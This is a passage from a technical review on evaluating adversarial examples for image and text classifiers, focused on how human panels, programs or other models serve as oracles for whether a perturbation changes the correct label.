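More than a quarter of the recorded failures were not clear errors, even at a budget considered safe in most tests. Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the model's score without the invalid images and got 79.49%. Leaving out only the ambiguous images and counting the model's answers on the deceptive ones as correct gives about 80.1%.

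They also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, which is where the claim that human accuracy on the benchmark levels off near 90% comes from. The estimate makes the large assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, although nobody labelled them. For the 2,629 images that people did see, it implies an average accuracy of about 64%. If some of the other 7,371 had also come to look like a different class, they would be invariance adversarial examples, and this study would have missed them.

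The figure of 727 could be too high or too low. The rule for validity is generous, since it requires only two correct answers out of four, and one of those may be GPT-4's. But the rule is applied only to the attacked version. People's accuracy on the same images before the attack was about 25% higher than 64%, so more than a tenth of their answers were still wrong. Some of the "ambiguous" images may therefore have been unclear from the start, in which case the attack did not change the judgement. The researchers had collected the labels needed to check this. The panel was also small, and its three judges had a stake in the result because they came from the team that trained the model. Bartoldson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they invite others to take a public version of the test.

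In the same paper, Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from a series of training runs to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, however much computing power developers use. They take the match between this prediction and the human figure as support for both numbers. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from attacks on one model, and they note that it doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them directly.

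The model under attack affects which alterations the attack finds. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks misled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, as one would expect if robust networks rely on the same features as people. A budget of 8/255 may therefore be safe in a test of an undefended network but unsafe in a test of the best defended one, even with the same photographs. This dependence on the model also casts doubt on their proposal to remove from the benchmark the images that an attack can make invalid. An attack on a different model would alter those images differently and might produce valid adversarial examples from them.

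### The lecture audience that sided with the model

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports another case at 8/255. The note defends a model Fort developed with Lakshminarayanan that combines predictions from many layers of a network. Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2024 that an attack reduced the model's robust accuracy to almost zero. Fort found that their program ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255.

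With the limit enforced, Fort measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. He calls the figure preliminary, and he used a stronger version of the model than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked. He then looked at the attacks that still succeeded and says many of them also changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. The model had changed its answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and the audience mostly agreed with the new answers.

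If those judgements are right, both changes in output were warranted, though a standard test would record them as failures. But the evidence is weak, because there were only two pictures, presumably chosen because they were striking. The note doesn't report how many people answered, how they voted, or any vote on the unaltered pictures. The short list of classes may also have pushed people towards an answer they would not have given unprompted. Fort has a stake in the result too, since his model looks better if its failures are really correct answers.

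Fort quotes replies from two of the attack's authors. Zhang agreed with his reading of the code, and Tramèr publicly called the error an "unfortunate mistake". The quoted replies are about the code and neither endorse nor dispute the claim about what people see, so the admission of a programming error does not support that claim.

The lecture is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' larger study, which found several hundred changed or unreadable images at the same budget. Together they make it hard to argue that a change of 8/255 never alters a judgement. Neither gives a reliable rate, and Fort writes that the effect occurs "not infrequently" and elsewhere "frequently", without a count.

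### Training with two kinds of alteration

If only some alterations within the budget change the right answer, a developer could train the model to respond differently to those than to the rest. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues try this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They aim for robustness at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some altered pictures still look like the original class and others begin to look like another. In one example, an altered picture of a frog looks partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still requires the answer "frog", and they blame such conflicts for the harm this training does at 16/255. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81% to 65%.

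Addepalli and colleagues want a model to resist nuisance changes and follow the oracle's judgement on qualitative changes, and they accept any output on unlabelable images. They can't ask people about every altered image during training, so they use two substitutes.

For qualitative changes, they attack the model they are training, with a large budget, and use its own response as a guide to what people would see. Attacks on a robust model tend to produce pictures that resemble the new class. Instead of requiring the original label, they train the model towards a blend of two sets of class probabilities:

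target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ)

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the unaltered picture, and f(x + δ) is its list for the heavily altered one. Suppose the model gives the original 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the heavily altered version 20% and 70%. With α = 0.5, the target for a moderately altered version is 55% "frog" and 37.5% "deer", so training no longer penalizes the model for assigning some probability to "deer".

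For nuisance changes, they let the attack raise the model's loss but penalise it for LPIPS distance from the original. They found that standard LPIPS didn't separate changes that alter the oracle's judgement from those that don't, while a version based on an adversarially trained network did. They therefore compute the distance from a running average of the model in training. Training is ordinary adversarial training until the perturbation budget reaches 12/255, three-quarters of its final size, and then alternates between the two kinds of step.

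The next table compares the results with those of AWP, a leading earlier method. The last column gives results for attacks that only query the model for its outputs. Addepalli and colleagues consider these attacks more likely to leave the oracle's judgement unchanged.

| Network and training method | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Query-only attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
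| Smaller network, two kinds of alteration | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |
| Larger network, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| Larger network, two kinds of alteration | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

The gains are modest but consistent, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. When the researchers removed both special treatments from the smaller network's training, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 77.2%, while its robust accuracy against one strong attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. That rise isn't necessarily an improvement, because an attack with this budget may have changed what some of the pictures show.

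No panel judged any of the altered pictures, so the study can't show that the trained model agrees with people more often. If an altered frog has come to look like a deer but the model still predicts "frog", the training will reinforce the error. The method also assumes that changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible and therefore safe. Redgrave and Czajka found that people could spot most changes of that size in photographs of birds, and Bartoldson and colleagues found changed human judgements on CIFAR-10 itself.

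Addepalli and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary way to choose budgets. From examples on two datasets, they conclude that low-contrast pictures change appearance at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which makes sense because an attack has less of the original to overcome. Their method's advantage over AWP was also greatest on the high-contrast pictures, where large changes are more likely to be nuisance changes. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they put the limit of imperceptible change at 4/255, half the figure for CIFAR-10. They set these limits by looking at examples, and a panel could test them.

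Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained more directly, on redrawn digits. They made 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' program. By their description, each came with the label of the digit it started from, which is wrong whenever the redrawing has worked. So they had ten people label the 500 digits and used the most common answer for each. The table's last column shows the share of Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made digits for which the model gave the human label.

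| Training | Unaltered digits | Small perturbations, ε = 0.3 | Hand-made redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with the starting labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

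The first two rows confirm, with a different network, that adversarial training makes a model worse at redrawn digits. Training on the redrawn digits afterwards recovered some of the lost accuracy when the labels came from people, but it removed much of the protection against small perturbations. Training on both kinds of attack at once gave the best compromise, and Rauter and colleagues calculate that it has the highest overall accuracy when redrawn digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks a model faces.

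Even so, 71% is lower than the 80% that the ordinary network achieved without training on redrawn digits. The experiment used only 500 redrawn digits for training, and the scores varied a lot between training rounds. At one point the model reached 87% on small perturbations and 76% on redrawn digits, but Rauter and colleagues chose that point using the test results, so scores on new digits might be lower.

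## Who or what serves as the oracle

Rauter and colleagues' models did better on redrawn digits when ten people had supplied the training labels. But ten people don't always agree, so a tester has to combine their answers into one judgement. The tester also decides which answers they may give and how long they may look. Any of these decisions can make a nuisance change count as a qualitative one, or the reverse.

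### Counting votes

The simplest rule is to take the answer with the most votes, as Fazlija and colleagues do in their definition. A stricter rule also sets a minimum share of the votes, such as the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues required for a new digit.

Suppose ten people all read a digit as a 3. Someone alters it, and now six of them read it as a 5 and four still read it as a 3. Under the most-votes rule, O(x) = 3 and O(x') = 5, so the alteration is a qualitative change. Under the 70% rule, it is neither a qualitative change nor a nuisance change, because neither label has seven votes.

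| Votes on the altered 3 | Most-votes rule | 70% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for "3" | Nuisance change | Nuisance change |
| 6 for "3", 4 for "5" | Nuisance change | Undecided |
| 4 for "3", 6 for "5" | Qualitative change | Undecided |
| 2 for "3", 8 for "5" | Qualitative change | Qualitative change |

The undecided digits should not be labelled ⊥, because everyone on the panel saw a digit and they disagreed only about which one. If the aim is to show that a model has made an error, the 70% rule seems better because it counts only the clear cases. But a tester who uses it should report how many altered inputs were undecided, since those will mostly lie near a border between classes.

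With few voters, the result also depends on who happens to be asked. If 60% of readers would call the altered digit a 5 and the rest a 3, a random panel of ten would choose "5" about 63% of the time, tie about 20% of the time and otherwise choose "3". A random panel of 51 would choose "5" about 93% of the time. Even-sized panels also need a rule for ties. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, collected ten votes per picture and used the majority to predict individual answers, scoring a tie as half right.

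Single votes are cheap. Reznik and colleagues paid 64 participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $250 in wages for 1,008 pictures. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid 2,571 people $1.50 each to label 200 pictures apiece, which gave them about 51 votes on every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set for less than $4,000. Labels for unaltered pictures can be reused indefinitely, but each new attack on each new model produces altered pictures that nobody has judged.

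People paid a fixed sum per session have a reason to rush, so researchers include checks to catch careless participants. Fazlija and colleagues mixed in three obviously corrupted pictures and three with a written instruction to choose a particular answer, and they excluded anyone who failed two of the six. They also recommend excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per picture. Reznik and colleagues showed each person 30 of the pictures a second time to see whether the answers matched. They excluded four people based on this and other checks.

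### Pictures that people already dispute

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree about some of its unaltered pictures. The pictures are only 32 pixels square, and some lie close to a border between classes. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how many people chose each of the ten classes for each picture.

A single label hides this disagreement. Suppose 26 people call an unaltered picture a cat and 25 call it a dog. If one person switches from "cat" to "dog" for an altered version, this counts as a qualitative change under the most-votes rule, though a second panel might have called the original a dog. Now suppose all 51 people call the original a cat, and 24 of them call the altered version a dog. This counts as a nuisance change because "cat" still has the most votes, even though nearly half the panel changed their answer.

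To avoid both mistakes, a tester can collect votes on the unaltered and the altered picture and check whether the vote shares differ by more than chance would explain. This needs about twice as many votes as judging only the altered pictures, but without votes on the unaltered ones, the tester may blame the attack for disagreement that was already there.

Careless clicking presumably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the vote shares instead of on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures less like the training data. The gains are small, but random clicks would not have produced them.

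Fazlija and colleagues leave out disputed pictures, because an attacker could otherwise claim success by moving the model from one acceptable label to another. This is sensible when scoring attacks, but it also removes the pictures whose label a small alteration is most likely to change. A study that leaves them out will therefore tend to underestimate how often small alterations change the label.

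### Fixed lists and free answers

Most panels choose labels from a list. For *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image models on distorted pictures, 19 students sorted pictures into 16 classes by clicking on icons. A list makes the votes easy to count and matches how a classifier works. With free answers, someone has to decide whether "puppy", "beagle" and "dog" are the same judgement.

People who must choose a label from a list will pick one, even if they would never have offered it unprompted. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can work out which label a machine has given to an image. One attack they tested makes a network label a subway train as a milk can by changing about 2% of the pixels, near the picture's border. Someone who correctly guesses that the machine answered "milk can" may still see a train, so the task does not measure the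 oracle's judgement.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, disputes how much such agreement between people and machines means. They found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Where it did occur, it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. In five experiments they varied the images, the available answers and the way the images were made. When they controlled these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

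A list without a "none of these" option also gives people no way to answer ⊥. Song et al. and Borji included one. Reznik et al. offered only two classes per picture, but people also marked each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". A picture should probably count as unlabelable if most of the panel is guessing, whichever class gets more votes.

### Perturbations that mislead people in a hurry

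*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, a 2018 study by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, tested whether perturbations made for image models also affect people. Attacks normally use the model's internal numbers, and researchers can't read the equivalent from a brain. The team therefore attacked ten networks at once, expecting a perturbation that fooled all ten to be more likely to work on people too. They also added a first step to each network that blurs the parts of the picture away from its centre, as the eye does.

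Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they had to distinguish one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random black-and-white patterns followed for 20 milliseconds each, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. The perturbation, up to 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, was large enough to see on the screen.

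A perturbation of that size might cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed two other networks' outputs less than 1.5% of the time. The table counts the people who were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on each kind of comparison picture.

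| Pair of classes | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The effect is real but modest, since about half of each group would appear in the last column if the direction of the perturbation made no difference. A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), appears to report the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants. It reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control.

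In another part of the 2018 experiment, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than blur the picture. But the answer "dog" is not the oracle's judgement of that picture, because someone with more time and a free choice would presumably say "aeroplane".

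### Smaller alterations and longer looks

Veerabadran and colleagues next tried much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a member of some class, such as a cat. They acknowledge that the question could sound absurd, since the picture might show an omelette. Each of their three main experiments with this design had nearly 400 participants.

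Even at 2 steps, the attack influenced people's choices. In one experiment, they chose the answer it was designed to produce on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that answer 85.3% of the time.

The participants were comparing two pictures of omelettes, and both were still recognisable as omelettes, so their choices are not evidence that an alteration of 2 steps changes what people think a picture shows. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures without a time limit, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. By the oracle's criterion, nearly all of these alterations are nuisance changes. The lean in participants' choices would matter only for a picture on which the votes were already almost equal.

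In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got far larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. Their 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal. The largest alterations in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per colour value on average. Two unrelated ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people recognising the animal.

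Perturbations made with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the perturbations were made with a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the starting picture. When these perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same perturbation budget, had no such effect.

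Gaziv and colleagues count answers as errors if they differ from the starting picture's label, and they describe the alterations as disrupting human perception. If people are the oracle, though, many of these alterations are qualitative changes, and a model that changed its answer in the same way would be right. It is hard to say how many, because there was no "none of these" button, and some of the 90% may be pictures in which people saw no animal. Some pictures also had answers from only two people, too few to settle the judgement on them. The number also depends on the rule used. If all the targeted pictures had the same 60% share, every one would be a qualitative change by the most-votes rule and none would be by the 70% rule.

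### The hurried judgement or the considered one

These studies gave people very different amounts of time.

| Study | Time to look at each picture | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 2 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | 9 |
| *LAION-C* | 2.5 seconds | 16 |
| Peterson and colleagues | No limit | 10 |
| Reznik and colleagues | No limit | 2 |

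When people serve as the oracle, their answer can depend on how long they have to decide. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (2025) found that people trade accuracy for speed when they classify pictures with altered colour, blur or added noise. Elsayed and colleagues include a picture of a spider that people in a hurry often took for a snake. If the oracle is the hurried judgement, the perturbation has changed the right answer to "snake", and a model that labels it "snake" is correct. If the oracle is the considered judgement, the picture is a valid adversarial example that fools both the model and people in a hurry.

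A viewer's considered judgement is a better oracle than a first glance. Someone who glimpses a snake and then sees on a longer look that it is a spider will say that the first answer was a mistake, but nobody corrects a careful answer by glancing at the picture again. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if "wrong" meant "different from what people say", no picture could fool people. They avoid this problem by treating the starting picture's label as correct and arguing that people with unlimited time would still give that label to the altered picture. In effect, they use the unhurried viewer as the oracle and test the hurried viewer alongside the model.

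Elsayed and colleagues offered little evidence for their assumption that the perturbations were nuisance changes for unhurried viewers. They invited readers to look at the printed pictures, and they asked 13 people by e-mail about the spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task on 50 people without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the perturbed pictures and 8.9% for those with the perturbation upside down. So most of the perturbations were nuisance changes for these viewers, but some may have hidden what people needed to see.

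More time does not always restore the original answer. Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect whether people looked for 100 milliseconds or 800. This suggests that their alterations change the considered judgement too, though 800 milliseconds is still a short look. The lack of a time limit doesn't guarantee careful thought. Peterson and colleagues set no limit, but they told participants to be quick as well as accurate, and participants spent less than five seconds on each picture.

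A hurried judgement is the right one for some purposes. If the task is to predict how drivers will read a road sign as they pass it, what they see at a glance is by definition the correct answer. A researcher who wants to know whether a model sees as well as a person can also fairly limit the person's time. But that study tests both the person and the model, so the correct answers have to come from another source.

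### Turning human tolerance into a requirement

Testers can save money by measuring people's tolerance for image changes once and reusing it. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues start from the principle that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a vision system's either. They turn this into requirements a program can check, using the task of deciding whether a photograph shows a car.

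They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise, and made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". About 2,000 people took part overall. The researchers scored the size of each alteration with an automated measure of image quality:

Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x')

VIF (Visual Information Fidelity) is 1 if the altered picture is as good as the original and approaches 0 as its visual information disappears. Alterations that are invisible or improve the picture get a Δv of 0. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by Δv and looked for the point where people's performance fell by more than chance would explain. For frost this gave two requirements:

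- Up to a Δv of 0.84, the system must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals.
- Up to a Δv of 0.91, the system must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered pictures.

The second requirement counts any change in the system's prediction as an error, so the test pictures need no labels, but a justified change can also be counted as an error. Hu and colleagues have more reason than most to use this requirement, because they measured beforehand how much alteration people tolerate.

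But their limits are averages. People's overall accuracy can stay steady even when frost completely hides the car in a few pictures, and a system that no longer detects a car in those pictures hasn't made an error. The limits also depend on the kind of picture. For the much coarser CIFAR-10 photographs, people tolerated frost up to 0.61.

The 200-millisecond viewing time probably makes the requirements too lenient, because people with more time would presumably recognise cars through thicker frost, which would raise the limits. Hu and colleagues chose the short time to compare people and machines fairly. For a self-driving car, a more useful limit would be how much frost a careful observer can see through.

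In another respect the test is strict, because a system passes only if the data show with 95% confidence that its performance hasn't dropped. ResNet-50, a widely used network, failed on added noise although its estimated loss of accuracy was less than half a percentage point. A system whose true accuracy was unchanged would fail about 95% of the time, so a failure may mean only that the system did no better on the altered pictures than on the originals.

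### Programs as oracles

For some tasks, a program is a better oracle than any panel of people. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. The question has a definite answer, and people in a hurry are bad at finding it, but a short program can compute it.

For malicious PDF files, the tester opens the altered file in a virtual machine, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and records what it does, such as which programs it starts or which files it changes. If it still does the same harm as the original, the correct label is still "malicious", and a detector that now lets the file through has made an error. If the alteration has broken the file so that it does nothing, the detector may be right to let it through.

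This check takes some computing time but no human labour, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the file looks like. Its mistakes are mostly failures to recognise malicious files. Recorded harm is good evidence that a file is malicious, but the absence of recorded harm doesn't prove that the file is safe. The file might act only on a certain date, or need a version of the PDF reader that the virtual machine lacks. The oracle would then wrongly judge the alteration qualitative, and a real failure of the detector would be counted as a correct answer. Running the original file under the same conditions guards against some of these mistakes, because if the original also does nothing, the set-up is at fault.

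### Another model as the judge

No simple program can determine whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, so testers sometimes use a second classifier. Borji did this with his heavily altered pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of four votes. A model can judge thousands of pictures quickly and cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

In the extreme case, the judge is the tested model itself. O and f are then the same function, so the test can never find the model wrong. A judge with weaknesses similar to the model's creates nearly the same problem. Suppose a perturbed image of a cat still looks like a cat to people, but the tested model and the judge both label it "dog". The tester will record a qualitative change that warranted the new output, and the error won't be counted. If only the judge is fooled, the tester will instead count the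 tested model's correct label, "cat", as an error.

Elsayed and colleagues showed how common shared mistakes can be among networks. They made perturbations using ten networks and tested them on two others, one of which had undergone adversarial training. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the classes and the type of test. Either of the two networks would therefore have been a poor oracle for the ten. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had designed the perturbations to fool many networks at once.

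Reznik and colleagues measured how well robust models can stand in for people. They took pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two labelled differently, each with high confidence. People then chose between the two labels. The table shows how often various predictors matched an individual person's choice.

| Predictor of one person's answer | Agreement |
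|---|---|
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.9% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| 17 robust models not used to make the pictures, on average | 67.3% |
| The four models used to make the pictures, each on its own pictures | 48.6% to 51.3% |

The design of the experiment largely explains the seemingly poor result in the last row. On every picture, two of the four models give opposite answers, so a person has to agree with exactly one of them, and the four figures average 50% whatever people say. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The results for the 17 other models are more useful for choosing a judge. These models agreed with people more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but much less often than a single human stranger did. The more robust ones agreed with people no more often than the rest, so high robust accuracy is no reason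 to trust a model as a judge.

Those pictures were selected because models disagree about them, and agreement on ordinary pictures would be much higher. But a tester mainly needs a judge for pictures that have just fooled a model, and these are also unlikely to be ordinary.

Newer models that handle both pictures and text may make different mistakes from older classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues tried one such model, GPT-4o, as a first check on whether altered pictures look altered. It consistently flagged pictures from four of the six attacks, while people noticed the alterations in all six. The test did not measure how well GPT-4o judges what the pictures show.

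A tester who uses a model as the judge can at least compare some of its verdicts with people's, starting with those that match the tested model's new answer, because any mistakes the two models share would be among them. At the wages that Reznik and colleagues paid, ten votes on each of 100 such pictures would cost about $25.

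## Applying the criterion to text and to systems that write

An attack on a photograph can make changes too small for anyone to notice. Text has no equivalent of this imperceptible noise, as Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion point out in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). The closest is swapping letters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "e", which a computer stores as different characters. Most attacks instead replace whole words. Readers can see these changes, and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

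As with pictures, limiting the size of the change doesn't guarantee that the judgement stays the same. Counting changed words is equivalent to using the L0 norm for pixels. Adding "not" to a 200-word review changes one word and can turn praise into complaint, while an editor could rephrase half the review without affecting its verdict. Many attacks therefore also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained program assigns to words or sentences so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

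An embedding program that learns from context may give "good" and "bad" similar lists of numbers because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence, though some embeddings correct for this by pushing antonyms apart. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that replacing one word affects the similarity score less as the text gets longer. A fixed limit on the score therefore allows more damage in a long review than in a short one.

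### A synonym and a near-synonym

Suppose a reviewer calls a film "surprisingly romantic" and a classifier correctly labels the review positive. An attacker then replaces "romantic" with a word that a thesaurus might list nearby. If the new word is "tender", the review is still praise, and a classifier that now outputs "negative" has made a mistake. If the new word is "sappy", most readers would take the phrase as a complaint, so "negative" is the correct label.

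An attack called TextFooler made the second swap in a real review, changing "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT, a language model that researchers often train as a classifier, changed its output from positive to negative, and this counted as a success for the attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) print the pair in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* as an example of an edit that fails to preserve meaning. They also give an example that does look like a model error. In it, the reviewer advises readers to skip a film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT label the sentence positive.

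Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves the oracle's judgement, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

An edit can also change a sentence's meaning without changing the judgement. In one of Przybyła and colleagues' tasks, detecting propaganda, a sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". An attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier went from labelling the sentence propaganda with 95% confidence to labelling it not propaganda with 55% confidence. The edit changes the logical relation between the two halves of the sentence, but "hysteria" is still a loaded word, so someone looking for propaganda would presumably give the same answer. Przybyła and colleagues accept it as a good adversarial example because the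 meaning has changed only a little, but the unchanged judgement is a better reason to accept it.

Their benchmark scores an attack by how similar the altered text is to the original and how much the model's output changes. In their tests, attacks on Gemma, a large language model, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the smaller BERT. Some of this difference could arise because the larger model understands more and so correctly changes its answer more often when the meaning really has changed.

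### Asking readers about attacked texts

Several teams have shown attacked texts to people but asked different questions. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) asked 378 people whether each text was positive or negative, the same task the classifier performs. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had five people label each text for tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had people label the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three people checked whether rewritten texts were fluent and stayed on topic.

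| Study | Question to the reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Is the meaning preserved, from 1 to 5? | Averages of 3.28 and 2.70 for two attacks; the researchers required 4 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Which label is right? | 20–30% had a new majority label; 30–40% had too little agreement |
| *Double Perturbation* | Positive or negative? | 29% changed where the model was vulnerable; 15% of the original examples changed |
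| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Positive or negative? | 28% of labels differed from the dataset's; 11% did for unaltered texts |
| *Beyond Global Scalars* | Is it fluent and on topic? | At least 92% were |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the adversarial texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the dataset's labels for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. Each participant labelled five adversarial and five unaltered texts from a pool of more than 3,000, so most texts presumably had only one or two readers, and the figures describe individual answers rather than a panel's vote.

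The nine attacks also varied widely around this average. People gave the dataset's label to about 87% of the texts from the least harmful attack, but to only 55% of those from two others, BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. Both use a language model to fill a gap with a word that fits the context. This probably explains the result, because "superb" and "dreadful" fit equally well in "The acting was ___". The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

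Readers' judgements of TextFooler's output depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues' readers were on average unsure whether it preserved meaning, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the original label to 86% of its texts, compared with 89% of unaltered ones. TextFooler seems often to distort a review without reversing its verdict.

This affects how to read Morris and colleagues' best-known result. They made TextFooler stricter by raising the required similarity of swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and adding a grammar checker. Readers then agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, but the attack's success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Removing only the grammar checker hardly raised the success rate, so the similarity limits caused most of the fall.

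Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. However, a strict limit also rejects harmless edits, so some of the successful attacks it ruled out were valid. For a model that only has to classify sentiment, the original success rates may be more accurate than the new ones.

TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, because its validity checks were weaker. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both search methods, GeneticAttack's method found more adversarial examples under both the loose and the strict settings.

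The highest figure in this literature comes from *Adversarial GLUE*, whose summary states that around 90% of attacked texts either change the original meaning or mislead people too. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts before people saw them, because they didn't fool three models at once or because too many words had changed. Of the texts that remained, 30–40% didn't get four matching votes out of five, and another 20–30% got a majority for a new label. People gave the other 30–50% their original label.

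Even those shares may not apply to attacks in general. An edit that changes the right answer should change the output of every good model, so keeping only the texts that fooled all three models may have raised the share of qualitative changes. *Double Perturbation* shows a similar selection effect. People changed their answer almost twice as often for sentences where a synonym swap changed the model's output, which suggests that models often fail on sentences that are borderline for people too.

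*Beyond Global Scalars* has the most favourable figure, but the question is irrelevant to its task. It tests classifiers that try to detect machine-written text. The right answer depends on how the text was produced, so the best oracle is a record of its production. A fluent rewrite that stays on topic could have come from a person or a machine.

### When the validity check makes the mistake

Attacks that use an embedding to check validity involve two models, and either can be wrong. In symbols, the attack succeeds if

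f(x') ≠ f(x) and S(x, x') ≥ ε

where S is the similarity score and ε here is the lowest score that the attack accepts. Morris calls x' a second-order adversarial example if the meaning has changed but S is still high enough. The tester then records an error by f, although the faulty model is S.

In his example, the first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the second is "Two men are sitting down". A model correctly outputs that the second follows from the first. An attack changes the second to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly outputs that the sentences now contradict. The similarity model rates the original and altered second sentences as close enough, so a standard test would count the model's new answer, though correct, as a failure.

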